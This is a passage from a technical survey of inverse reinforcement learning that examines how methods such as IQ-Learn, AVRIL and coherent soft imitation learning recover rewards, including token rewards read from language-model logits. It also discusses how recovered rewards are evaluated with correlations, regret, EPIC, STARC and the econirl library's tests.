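In general, let $p$ be the total probability that the softmax gives to the unseen actions in the next state $s'$. These actions raise $V(s')$ by $-\log(1-p)$ and lower the reward of the step into $s'$ by $\gamma$ times that amount. Here $p$ is one half. If the expert visited state 2 often, the cloning term would make $p$ small, and at $p=0.01$ the reward would fall by only 0.005. If state 2 appears only as a successor, the data contain no expert choice there that would make the third action less likely.

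Large action sets make this worse. Many untrained networks output Q-values near zero, and a thousand unseen actions with a Q-value of zero would raise $V(2)$ to 6.9 and lower the reward of Right to $-2.8$.

### Clips, limits and reward networks

In deep inverse Q-learning, the clip on the log-probabilities of actions the expert never takes also affects the rewards of recorded actions. In a state with two actions where the expert always takes $a$, and with a clip at $\log 0.001$, the training target that Kalweit and colleagues use for the reward of $a$ is approximately

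$$6.9+r(s,b)+Q^{\text{Sh}}(s,b)-Q^{\text{Sh}}(s,a),$$

where $Q^{\text{Sh}}$ is the shifted Q-function, the discounted value of what comes next. Only the last term has data behind it. The 6.9 comes from the clip, and the networks extrapolate the two terms for $b$. So even a step with thousands of examples gets a reward that depends on guesses about the alternative.

A limit on the range of $Q$ applies to all states and actions, including those without data, but it is loose. If rewards in the two-state example can't exceed $\ln3$ in absolute value and there are three actions, the limit that Garg and colleagues use allows Q-values up to $\ln81$. An unseen action with that Q-value would lower the reward of Right in state 1 to $-1.53$. Where a sensible distance exists, smoothness limits are tighter near the data. If the reward can change by at most $K$ per unit of distance, the reward at distance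 $d$ from a recorded step can differ from that step's reward by at most $Kd$.

Another option is to train a separate reward network on the implicit rewards of the recorded steps. It takes only $s$ and $a$ as inputs, so it can predict a reward even where the next state is unknown. But if all its training examples are the expert's own choices, they include no examples of bad actions. If an expert always turns left at a junction, for example, the squared penalty keeps the reward for left near zero, while the Q-value for right falls steadily. A network trained only on the left turns can fit them by returning zero for both directions, which loses the difference between left and right that the Q-function had learned.

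### Conservative Q-learning

*BiCQL-ML* combines a reward network with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of actions missing from the data. It alternates between two updates. The first holds the reward network $r_\theta$ fixed and trains $Q$ to minimize

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-r_\theta(s,a)-\gamma V(s')\big)^2\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s)-Q(s,a)\big],$$

with $V(s')$ taken from a periodically updated copy of the network. The other holds $Q$ fixed and trains $r_\theta(s,a)$ to predict $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$. The paper calls this target a soft advantage, but it is the implicit reward of a single transition. The stated goal is to find the reward that makes the expert's actions most likely. With $Q$ fixed, however, that likelihood doesn't depend on the reward, so the regression takes its place.

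The conservative term is $\alpha$ times the cloning loss, so it has the same effect on unseen actions as the cloning term in offline IQ-Learn. If state 2 has recorded actions, the term would lower the value of the third action there and move the reward of Right in state 1 from $-0.35$ back toward zero. It doesn't act on states that appear only as successors.

It also has little effect on the reward of the unseen action itself. In the paper's pseudocode, the reward network trains only on expert demonstrations (although the formula in the text averages over the whole dataset). The Q-function may assign a very low value to an unseen action, but the reward network never gets that value as a target.

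The paper proves that the two updates converge to a unique reward, assuming that each full round shrinks the distance between any two candidate rewards. That assumption can't hold for a flexible reward network in a process that never ends. If a constant $c$ is added to the reward, the first update raises every Q-value by $c/(1-\gamma)$. The second update subtracts $\gamma$ times the new value and returns the same extra $c$, so the level of the reward stays where it started.

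The paper tests the rewards by using soft actor-critic to train a new policy on each in the simulator, on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant. With one expert trajectory, the resulting policies beat cloning, ValueDICE and an adversarial method on every task except HalfCheetah, where ValueDICE was slightly ahead. With ten trajectories, BiCQL-ML was better or about equal on all four. A policy that learns in the simulator passes through many states missing from the demonstrations, so the reward must extrapolate reasonably well to them. But the paper has no run without the conservative term, so the results don't show whether conservatism is the reason. The cloned policy also wasn't trained in the simulator, unlike the new policies.

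### A distribution over rewards

Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that an implicit reward can be evaluated only at demonstrated points, and only approximately even there. Their method, AVRIL, trains a Q-network to imitate the expert and a second network that gives a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for the reward at any point. For each recorded step, it maximizes

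$$\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)-\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,1)\big)+\lambda\log\mathcal N\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma Q(s',a');\,\mu,\sigma^2\big).$$

The first term is the behavioral cloning objective. The second keeps the reward distribution close to the prior, a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. The third makes the reward implied by the Q-network probable under the reward distribution.

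AVRIL subtracts the value of the recorded next action $a'$ instead of the soft value used in the inverse Bellman equation, so an unseen action at the next state can't distort the reward. This suits an expert with ordinary Q-values. For the soft expert in the two-state example, however, it leaves out the entropy of the choice in state 2, so Right in state 1 gets an average reward of 0.28 instead of zero.

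The variance is supposed to show where the data say little. But suppose the mean matches the implied reward at some recorded point. The terms that involve the variance are then

$$\tfrac12(1-\lambda)\log\sigma^2-\tfrac12\sigma^2,$$

and they are largest at $\sigma^2=1-\lambda$. The number of visits has dropped out, so one visit and a thousand give the same uncertainty. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the variance collapses to zero. (If the implied rewards at that point disagree with one another, their spread adds to the variance.) In a gridworld, Chan and van der Schaar found high uncertainty roughly where the expert hadn't been. That is the right pattern, but the contrast between visited and unvisited states depends on $\lambda$, which the analyst chooses.

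Bajgar and colleagues tested AVRIL's uncertainty estimates on 100 random gridworlds of 64 cells, with five demonstrations of five steps each, so at least 39 cells had no data. They gave AVRIL the transition probabilities and used the $\lambda$ that worked best for it. AVRIL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in only 52% of states, compared with 90% for their own method, QVIRL. On a scale where random behavior scores 0 and the best policy scores 100, policies based on the mean reward scored $-22$ for AVRIL and 71 for QVIRL. In a separate grid of nine cells, raising $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.5 removed nearly all of AVRIL's uncertainty, while lowering it to 0.1 made the posterior essentially the same as the prior.

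QVIRL did well partly because it could use the known transition probabilities to compare its rewards with the prior in every cell. In continuous environments it makes this comparison only at sampled transitions, so Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding transitions from outside the demonstrations, such as those logged from a non-expert policy. They also tried a policy that optimizes for the worst tenth of plausible rewards. QVIRL's score in those worst cases rose only from 49.0 to 49.7, while its true return fell by about four points.

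AVRIL's main application was intensive care, where no true reward is available. Chan and van der Schaar used daily hospital records to predict whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator and, in a second task, whether they would also give antibiotics. AVRIL had the highest accuracy in both. For an otherwise average patient, the learned reward for ventilation rose sharply as blood oxygen fell below the average. This makes medical sense, but the curve varies only blood oxygen and holds all other measurements fixed. Patients with very low oxygen are rarely average in every other respect, so part of the curve may be extrapolation.

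### Returning to a prior

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, choose the reward's behavior off the data in advance. They clone the expert and define the reward as

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{p(a\mid s)},$$

where $p$ is a prior policy, usually uniform, and $\alpha$ is a temperature. This is the log-probability reward measured against the prior. Watson and colleagues want it to be at least zero for demonstrated actions, negative for other actions in demonstrated states, and exactly zero for every action in any other state.

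The pattern fits an expert who nearly always does the same thing. Any action the expert chooses with lower probability than the prior assigns it gets a negative reward. In the two-state example, with a uniform prior and $\alpha=1$, Left gets $-0.41$ in state 1 and $-0.69$ in state 2, although the expert does take it.

The reward is zero in unseen states only if the cloned policy returns to the prior away from the data. Ordinary networks often don't do this. A classifier may be almost certain of an arbitrary action far from its training examples, and this formula would then reward that action. Watson and colleagues therefore build networks that approximate a stationary Gaussian process, whose predictions return to the prior far from the data. *BiCQL-ML* and AVRIL have no such guarantee for their reward networks. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*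 (2026) adapts the approach to fine-tuning large robot policies.

Whether a reward of zero in unseen states draws an agent back toward familiar ones depends on the temperature of the later training, because the penalty for departing from the prior is proportional to that temperature. Suppose the expert always takes the same one of two actions in some state. With $\alpha=1$, repeating that action earns a reward of $\ln2=0.69$ per step. If the later temperature is also 1, the penalty is 0.69 as well, so the familiar state is worth no more than an unseen one and the clone is already optimal. At a temperature of 0.1, the penalty is 0.07, so the agent gains 0.62 per step by returning. The algorithm of Watson and colleagues has a separate temperature for this stage.

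### Can dynamics fill in an unvisited state?

Garg and colleagues argue that a method that uses the dynamics can learn how to act in states the expert never visited. They illustrate this with the Loop MDP, which has three states and episodes of 100 steps. In state $s_0$, action $a_1$ leads to $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability. In $s_2$, action $a_1$ leads back to $s_1$. The only demonstration goes from $s_0$ to $s_1$ and never visits $s_2$. Cloning scored 54 because it chose the wrong action in $s_2$, while IQ-Learn scored the full 100.

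That was the online version of IQ-Learn. During training, the learner landed in $s_2$ about half the time, tried the actions there and recorded where they led. It learned about $s_2$ from this experience, which a fixed dataset can't supply.

The offline loss contains no Q-value for $s_2$, which the data doesn't include even as a successor. With a Q-table initialized to zero, the policy would choose at random in $s_2$, while a network would extrapolate from $s_0$ and $s_1$. A better loss wouldn't help, because the demonstration would be identical in a second Loop MDP where the two actions in $s_2$ have swapped effects. Any offline method without further information would learn the same policy for both MDPs, and that policy would be wrong in at least one of them.

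Other experiments by Garg and colleagues fit this argument. They trained on ordinary LunarLander demonstrations and then started the lander near the top-left corner of the screen. Offline, it usually flew out of the frame. Online, with ten demonstrations, it learned to move back to the center and land. They also tested a robot arm that has to reach a randomly placed target, where the expert scores about 990:

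| Demonstrations | Offline IQ-Learn | Online IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 271 |
| 5 | 120 | 485 |
| 10 | 211 | 545 |
| 20 | 325 | 735 |

Garg and colleagues attribute the low offline scores to rewards that overfit to the demonstrated targets. Cloning needed 50 demonstrations to reach 325, so the offline method generalized better between related targets, but it still fell far short of the expert.

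Dynamics learned from a source other than the demonstrations can help offline. Suppose a clumsy robot's log records that in $s_2$, $a_1$ leads to $s_1$ and the other action stays in $s_2$. If the analyst also assumes that both actions in $s_2$ have the same reward, the log-odds of $a_1$ there are $\gamma\,[V(s_1)-V(s_2)]$, so the agent is more likely to go back to $s_1$ than to stay whenever $s_1$ has the higher value. The log provides the transitions, but the demonstration can't test the assumption of equal rewards in $s_2$.

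## Token rewards read from language models

In text generation, unlike in the Loop MDP, the analyst doesn't need outside data to learn where untried actions lead. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) models text generation as a decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the current state with that token appended, except that an end token leads to an absorbing state with no reward. The analyst therefore knows the next state for every token in the vocabulary, including tokens that no demonstrator chose.

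A deterministic next state also removes the single-sample bias, but only while the model writes alone. In a conversation, the user writes part of the next state, so recovering the reward again requires an average over possible next states.

Texts also form a tree, because each text has only one history and no state can recur. The discount factor can therefore be 1, which the contraction argument doesn't allow. *From r to Q* (2024) proves that rewards and Q-functions still match one to one in this tree, by working backward from the ends of texts. Nothing follows the last token, so its Q-value equals its reward. That Q-value determines the value one token earlier, and so on back to the prompt.

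A language model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax of the logits gives the next-token probabilities. Reading the logits as soft Q-values turns the inverse Bellman equation into

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma V(s'),$$

where $s'$ is the text $s$ followed by the token $a$, and $V$ is the soft value of the logits. One pass of the model over a finished text gives the logits at every position, and so all of its token rewards.

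### The reward of a whole answer

Let $x$ be the prompt and $y$ an answer of $H$ tokens. With $\gamma=1$, the intermediate values cancel, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)=\log\pi(y\mid x)+V(x)-V(\text{end}).$$

The model would produce logits after the end token too, so the code has to set the last value to zero by hand.

Suppose that after a yes-or-no question the logits are 2 for "yes" and 1 for "no", so $V(x)=2.31$. After "yes", the end token has a logit of 5 and all other tokens have very low logits, so the value there is about 5. The reward is then about $2-5=-3$ for "yes" and 5 for the end token. These rewards sum to 2, which is the answer's log-probability of $-0.31$ plus the prompt's value of 2.31.

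For two complete answers to the same prompt, $V(x)$ cancels, so the reward ranks them exactly as their likelihoods do. The demonstrations don't determine how to divide the reward among an answer's tokens. If $V$ is zero everywhere, each token's reward is its log-probability. If $V(s)$ is instead $V(x)$ plus the log-probability of the text so far, every token before the last gets zero and the end token gets the answer's total reward. Both rewards produce the same model. A reward that does more than rank answers by likelihood requires another input, such as a second model for comparison or a set of checked answers.

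### Scoring answers with an existing model

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a usable reward, called the endogenous reward. Offline IQ-Learn without its penalty maximizes the same likelihood as next-token training, so the model's logits are also a solution to the IQ-Learn objective.

They accept that the true reward can't be recovered, and instead bound the error in comparisons between answers, using only the answers' likelihoods. If every token's log-probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's and the temperature is one, the predicted chance that one $H$-token answer beats another is off by at most $H\varepsilon/2$.

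A second theorem bounds how far a new policy, trained to maximize the endogenous reward, falls short of the expert. This bound grows linearly with $H$, while the bound for the original model grows with $H^2$. Both bounds are for reward alone, although the theorem's expert maximizes reward plus entropy. When entropy is included, the original model's shortfall is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its distribution over answers from the expert's. This divergence is at most $H\varepsilon$, so the original model also has a linear bound.

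In most of its experiments, *Generalist Reward Models* replaces the plain sum with a weighted one, multiplying the reward of the $h$-th token by $0.95^{h-1}$ on the grounds that early tokens influence later ones. The first 14 tokens then carry half the total weight, and the 200th has a weight of about 0.00004, so the final answer in a long mathematical solution barely affects the score. The intermediate values also no longer cancel, so the score depends on more than likelihood.

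On RM-Bench, a test of picking the better of two answers, the endogenous reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 70.2% of the time. The best of four trained reward models scored 70.1%, and the best method that prompted the same Qwen model for a verdict scored 64.6%. The endogenous reward did best on chat, with 84.7%, but three of the four trained models beat it on both mathematics and code. Because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is instruction-tuned, the result doesn't show that pretraining alone supplies such a reward.

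The score also changes with the instruction in the prompt. On pairs of answers judged by academic preferences, accuracy was 77% with an academic instruction and 30% with one about entertainment.

Li, Xu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on its own endogenous reward, using problems from the MATH dataset. Its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 33.0 to 38.8. In one example, the original model switched to writing Python code and made up the output, while the trained model gave a short, clear solution. They compared the trained model only with the original, not with one trained on log-probability alone, so the result doesn't show that the value terms caused the gain.

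### Is the value an accident of training?

The main objection to the token reward is that next-token training determines the logits only up to an additive constant at each position. In the yes-or-no example, adding 10 to every logit after "yes" leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the model would write the same text, but the two token rewards become $-13$ and 15. Their total is still 2, but with the weights of 1 and 0.95 from the experiments, the score falls from 1.75 to 1.25.

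Training doesn't correct such a shift, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at a position sums to zero. The level still shifts as the network learns the differences between logits, because the weights are shared. Wulfmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the values in a pretrained model's logits "can be arbitrarily inaccurate". *Q-SFT* (2024) also calls value learning very different from next-token prediction, and notes that fine-tuning a language model to learn values usually means adding new output layers. The proposition in *Generalist Reward Models* doesn't answer this objection, because it shows only that the logits are one solution, and adding any function of the text to them gives another.

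One reply is to drop the values. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, treat supervised fine-tuning as IQ-Learn with $\gamma=1$ and no penalty, and build a reward from the fine-tuned model's $\log\pi$. Rewarding $\log\pi$ directly would favor short answers, since every extra token adds a negative number. They therefore subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning:

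$$\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi_{\text{final}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\text{half}}(a\mid s).$$

This reward has the same form as Watson and colleagues', with the half-trained model as the prior. It measures what the second half of fine-tuning changed, which the final model's likelihood alone doesn't show. In one illustration, a worked solution has 2.2 in place of 1.2, and the wrong digit gets a low reward.

They also prove that errors in the reward are no larger than a multiple of the errors in the policy. The proof requires a strongly convex penalty on the reward. Their version of fine-tuning has no such penalty, so the proof doesn't apply to the reward they use.

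They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 prompts and answers from the Open-Orca dataset, then trained them further with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The table gives win rates against the fine-tuned model on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. SPIN and GSIL are other methods that learn from demonstrations and the model's own answers.

| Model | SPIN | GSIL | $\hat r$, all at the end | $\hat r$, token by token | With $V$ | $\log\pi$ alone |
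|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 53.3 | 56.7 | 60.3 | 62.5 | 59.3 | 46.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51.4 | 53.3 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 52.9 | 44.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.0 | 54.8 | 49.8 | 60.7 | 51.8 | 40.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.7 | 57.1 | 58.0 | 58.9 | 56.0 | 48.1 |

Token-by-token rewards did best on all four models. Their advantage over giving the same total reward at the end probably comes from less noisy gradients, since the average gradient is the same in both cases.

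The runs with $V$ are directly relevant to the objection. They scored lower, which *Beyond Imitation* takes as evidence that $V$ is noisy. In theory, $V$ shouldn't change the average gradient, because it only adds a term that depends on the text so far.

But the formula printed for these runs doesn't include a checkpoint. If the runs followed that formula, the right comparison is with $\log\pi$ alone, and adding $V$ raised the win rate by 8 to 13 points. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the values in the logits are useful.

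Dropping $V$ also leaves a reward made entirely of likelihoods. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compare such implicit reward models with explicit ones, which add a linear output layer to the same language model. They report that implicit models tend to generalize worse, especially to unfamiliar data, even with the same training data and loss.

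### Training the values

Wulfmeier and colleagues instead keep $V$ and train it. They start from a pretrained model's logits and continue training them as Q-values, using IQ-Learn's squared penalty to set their level at each position.

They compared the method with plain likelihood training on T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters and a small PaLM2 model, and with an adversarial method on T5 only. On English-to-German translation, with 285 million examples, the offline version raised the BLEU score (overlap with reference translations) from 32.3 to 34.6, using the penalty strength that did best on separate development data. Each update took 4% longer than in likelihood training on the smallest T5 model and 31% longer on the largest.

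Wulfmeier and colleagues also checked whether the total reward of a generated text tracks its quality. The rank correlation was 0.64 with a standard overlap score for summaries, 0.43 with BLEU for translations, and 0.17 with correctness on school mathematics problems. For models trained on likelihood alone, the three correlations were between $-0.05$ and $-0.02$, which fits the objection that these models' values are arbitrary.

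However, the higher correlations come from an online version that mixes in 10% of the model's own texts, so they aren't evidence about rewards from fixed demonstrations. Wulfmeier and colleagues found this mixing important for consistent results. Online data mattered less for the policy itself, making the texts more varied but hardly more accurate. A text generator can't delete a wrong token, so practice in recovering from mistakes helps it less than it helps a robot.

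Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, begin with the endogenous reward but object that it measures how likely a step is, rather than whether it is sound. Their method samples 64 answers to each question, keeps those that pass a verifier, and builds a consensus distribution from them. With a temperature of $\alpha$, the new reward is

$$\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+\beta\big[D(s)-\gamma D(s')\big],$$

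where $D$ is the divergence of the current policy from the consensus. The logit values cancel out of this formula, so the objection about their level no longer applies.

On the MATH benchmark with Qwen2.5-72B, the base model scored 46.2%, the endogenous reward 53.9% and LC-ERD 65.2%. The bracketed term is potential shaping, so it couldn't change which policy is best if $D$ were fixed. But $D$ changes during training, and removing the potential lowered LC-ERD's score to 58.4%. LC-ERD also trains the logits directly toward the consensus. Much of its advantage may come from the verified answers, which contain information that demonstrations don't.

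### Whose preferences?

As with any demonstrations, a language model's good fit to pretraining text is not evidence that the people who wrote the text were Boltzmann-rational, and there are good reasons to doubt that they were.

The theorems in *Generalist Reward Models* assume one expert with one reward, but web text has millions of authors with different aims. Suppose 90% of the people who answer some question online repeat a popular error, 10% give the correct answer, and all of them are sure they are right. The error then gets a reward $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ higher than the correct answer. This difference measures only how common the error is, not how strongly anyone prefers it. Li, Xu and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward could amplify the model's existing biases.

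Authors also know things that aren't in the text so far. If a weather diary records sun on 70% of days and rain on the rest, the reward for "sun" is 0.85 higher than for "rain", assuming equal values afterward, even though the diarist was only reporting the weather. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) points out that web text also generally leaves out intermediate reasoning steps, so a conclusion that took an hour of scratch work looks like a single choice of words.

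Fine-tuning data are a better match, since their writers at least share the task of answering the prompt well. The match is better still when the demonstrator is a model trained on a reward. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) uses a language model trained with human feedback as the expert and tries to infer the reward it was trained on, using a max-margin method instead of the inverse Bellman equation.

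Such training usually includes a penalty, with some weight $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model. If it reaches its optimum, the reward of a whole answer is

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}+C(x),$$

where $C(x)$ depends only on the prompt. An analyst with both models and $\beta$ could then recover the true difference in reward between any two answers to the same prompt. The trained model's likelihood alone wouldn't be enough, because it also reflects what the starting model already tended to write.

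## How closely recovered rewards match the true ones

To check a recovered reward, a researcher needs the true one, so the expert usually has to be a program in a simulator or game. The researcher can then compare the two rewards number by number, or compare the behavior they lead to. Either test can accept a wrong reward or reject one that differs from the true reward only in harmless ways.

### Correlation, by step and by episode

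The most common measure is the Pearson correlation between the recovered and true rewards. It is 1 when one is an increasing linear function of the other and $-1$ when the function is decreasing. Researchers compute it over either single steps or the total rewards of whole episodes, and the two results can be completely different.

Shaping can ruin the per-step figure without changing behavior. In the two-state example, give state 2 a potential of $-3$. Right in state 1 then earns 1.5 instead of 0, while in state 2 Left earns $-3$ instead of 0 and Right earns $-1.90$ instead of 1.10. The expert behaves exactly as before, and all three routes keep their discounted totals. But over the expert's steps, counted equally, the two rewards have a correlation of $-0.64$. (The totals agree only with discounting. Added up without it, as benchmark scores usually are, they have a correlation of just 0.10.)

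Episode totals can also hide errors in single steps. Suppose a robot's true reward alternates between 2 and 4, and the recovered reward is 4 when the true one is 2, and 2 when the true one is 4. In episodes of 100, 500 and 1,000 steps, both rewards add up to 300, 1,500 and 3,000, so the totals correlate perfectly. But the per-step correlation is $-1$, and an agent that maximized the recovered reward would always pick the worse kind of step if it could choose between them.

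Even a perfect per-step correlation doesn't guarantee the right behavior, because correlation doesn't depend on the level of the reward. If we subtract 2 from all four rewards in the two-state example but leave the end of the episode at zero, the correlation is still 1. But going Left now gives a return of −2 and going Right twice gives −2.45, so the best policy is to end the episode at once.

### Tests of behavior

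A second kind of test measures regret, the value that the best policy for the recovered reward loses under the true reward. Shaping doesn't change regret as long as the environment stays the same, which is how a wrong reward could score almost perfectly in Objectworld.

Finding the best policy exactly is possible only in small environments. In larger ones, researchers train a new agent on the recovered reward. In theory this should work in the original environment, since solving the soft Bellman equation for an implicit reward returns the policy it came from. *EvIL* (2024) reports that in practice, rewards from conventional inverse reinforcement learning consistently fail to produce optimal agents when training starts from scratch, even in that environment. One likely reason is that an untrained agent spends its time in states the expert never visited, where the reward is an extrapolation.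 Retraining can also fail because of the new agent's training algorithm, so it helps to train another agent on the true reward for comparison.

Retraining on the expert's own data is a much weaker test. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) points out that the reward has little effect on offline reinforcement learning when the dataset contains only expert demonstrations, and the agent ends up imitating them. The paper therefore adds two reference runs, one with the true reward and one with every reward set to zero. If an agent trained with zero rewards scores as well as one trained with the recovered reward, the score can't be used to judge the recovered reward.

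The most demanding behavioral test evaluates the recovered reward under changed dynamics. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a standard definition under which a reward is "disentangled" if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of transition probabilities in some collection. A test can cover only a few of these sets, and good results on those don't show that the optimal policies match under the others.

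Learning from experts in two environments can make a reward transferable, but the theory assumed that the analyst knows the experts' policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) proves that the theory's condition for transfer no longer guarantees it when the analyst has only demonstrations. The two-state example showed why, since a small error in the measured choices became a large error in the value of state 2 when the second environment differed only slightly from the first.

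### Distances that ignore shaping

One can also remove the shaping before comparing the numbers. EPIC, which *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced, first converts each reward to a standard form:

$$C(r)(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\,r(s',A,S')-r(s,A,S')-\gamma\,r(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are states drawn independently from a chosen distribution, and $A$ is a random action. A potential changes the average rewards from $s$ and $s'$ by enough to cancel its effect on $r$. The EPIC distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two standard forms. It ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for a perfect reversal.

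EPIC draws $S$ and $S'$ independently, so it includes transitions that can't happen, such as a robot jumping across a room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward is inaccurate on such inputs. EPIC can also assign a nonzero distance to two implicit rewards that lead to identical behavior. Their shaping terms contain the value of the states that actually follow an action, and EPIC doesn't use the environment's dynamics to determine those states.

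*STARC* (2023) shows that EPIC is equivalent to scaling the two standard forms to length one and taking half the distance between them. STARC distances have the same structure, but the version that Skalse and Abate use takes the true transitions into account. In that version, a reward's standard form is the smallest reward, by sum of squares, among all those that differ from it by shaping or by redistribution among next states. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Without these steps, an ordinary distance can be large between a reward and its double, which rank all policies alike, and small between a tiny reward and its negative, which rank them in opposite orders.

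A STARC distance of zero holds only for the transitions and discount factor used to compute it. In the two-state example, $\log\pi$ is at distance zero from the true reward, but it predicts that the expert's behavior won't change when Right starts to fail half the time.

### IQ-Learn's own figures

Garg and colleagues report Pearson correlations between the rewards IQ-Learn recovered and the true rewards on five tasks. The correlation was 0.99 on CartPole and Hopper, 0.92 on LunarLander and 0.86 on Half-Cheetah. It was lowest on the Atari game Pong, at 0.67.

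On Hopper, with ten demonstrations, GAIL (an adversarial imitation method) reached 0.90 and SQIL 0.72. Garg and colleagues conclude that IQ-Learn's rewards are almost linear in the true rewards and suitable for inverse reinforcement learning.

That conclusion is too strong, because the Hopper figure compares episode totals. Episodes can end early when the robot falls, and longer episodes generally earn more. The totals of a recovered reward that is positive on most steps could therefore correlate highly with the true totals, even if the reward doesn't show which steps are good. The CartPole figure can't be a per-step correlation either, because the standard task gives a reward of 1 on every step and the correlation with a constant is undefined. Totals of any constant positive reward would have a correlation of 1 with the true totals.

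Most of these figures also don't come from fixed datasets. Garg and colleagues describe only online training for their MuJoCo and Atari agents, including those for Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Pong. They ran both offline and online experiments on CartPole and LunarLander, and don't specify which produced the correlations.

Garg and colleagues also compared IQ-Learn with an open-source version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on a grid small enough for tables. IQ-Learn skipped the backward pass that computes soft values for each new guess at the reward, and it ran more than three times as fast. The rewards recovered by the two methods look very similar on maps of the grid, but there is no numerical measure of error. The agreement is some evidence that the implementation works, though both methods could still be wrong about the reward. Garg and colleagues caution that the recovered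 rewards depend on the dynamics, so they can't simply be transferred to a new environment.

### Independent tests

Others have found much larger errors. In the GLADIUS paper's tests on the bus-engine problem, IQ-Learn's average error in the reward was over 100%.

The econirl library tests IQ-Learn on simulated experts whose rewards, values and policies are known. In econirl's *Simulation Study*, a run passes if the policy is within 0.05 of the true policy in total variation distance, the normalized root-mean-square error in the reward is at most 0.1, and the regret is at most 0.05. The library measures regret after a payoff shifts, the dynamics change, or one action is penalized.

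| | Table for $Q$ | Neural network for $Q$ | State-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 21 | 81 | 21 |
| Observations | 160,000 | 160,000 | 40,000 |
| Policy distance | 0.041 | 0.069 | 0.037 |
| Error in reward | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Error in $Q$ | 0.48 | 1.42 | 0.55 |
| Regret, new payoff | 0.012 | 0.092 | 0.035 |
| Regret, new dynamics | 0.022 | 0.390 | 0.056 |
| Regret, penalized action | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.020 |

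The recovered reward fails in all three settings, even where the policy passes. Part of this error may be harmless, since IQ-Learn's penalty selects a small reward from the family of rewards that differ only by shaping, and the measure counts shaping as error. But the neural network's error isn't harmless, because the network lost far more value than the limit allows when the dynamics changed. The policy in the first column is also less accurate than expected with an average of 7,600 observations per state. The penalty pulls the policy toward choosing all actions equally often, which probably explains most of that gap.

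The low regret in the first column doesn't prove the reward is good either. According to econirl, the policy happened to do well under the changes the library tried. The library also doesn't count a run as valid for predicting responses to change if the demonstrations cover only a third of the states, even if every other number passes.

econirl's *Bus engine replacement* (2026) shows how far policy and reward can come apart. All methods saw the same data, from 500 buses over 80 periods. IQ-Learn's policy was within 0.042 of the truth, but its reward lost 0.47 in value even in the original environment. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which knew the form of the costs, lost 0.0007. A deep version of that method had a policy distance of only 0.009 and lost 3.3.

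These losses probably arise when the library summarizes the reward as a weighted sum of an operating cost and a replacement cost, since solving for the best policy under an exact implicit reward should return the fitted policy. For IQ-Learn, the fitted operating cost was $-0.016$ per unit of mileage, compared with a true cost of 0.01, so worn engines look cheaper to run than new ones. According to the library's warning, such parameters shouldn't be read literally because the reward is only partially identified. An analyst who wants a short formula for the expert's preferences would also have to summarize the reward.

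GLADIUS, which uses an anchor, did better in this comparison but not as well as in its developers' own tests. Its policy distance was 0.0095 and its regret was 0.077. Its estimate of the replacement cost was 2.03, close to the true 2.0, but its estimate of the operating cost was 0.029, nearly three times the true value. In a separate econirl *Simulation Study*, GLADIUS recovered the policy and the Q-function reasonably well, but the level of its implicit reward failed the test, even with a valid anchor and data on every state-action pair.

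In econirl's *Gridworld navigation* (2026), every demonstration starts in the same corner of an 8 by 8 grid and heads for a goal in the opposite corner, so the data rarely cover the rest of the grid. IQ-Learn had the worst policy of the twelve methods, at a distance of 0.62 from the true policy, compared with 0.13 for behavioral cloning. The library omits regret here on the grounds that the step penalty and the distance to the goal are the same for every action in a state, and so cancel out of the expert's choices. This is true of the immediate rewards, but an action also changes the distance at the next step, so a forward-looking expert's choices carry some information about the distance term.

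### When the expert doesn't fit the model

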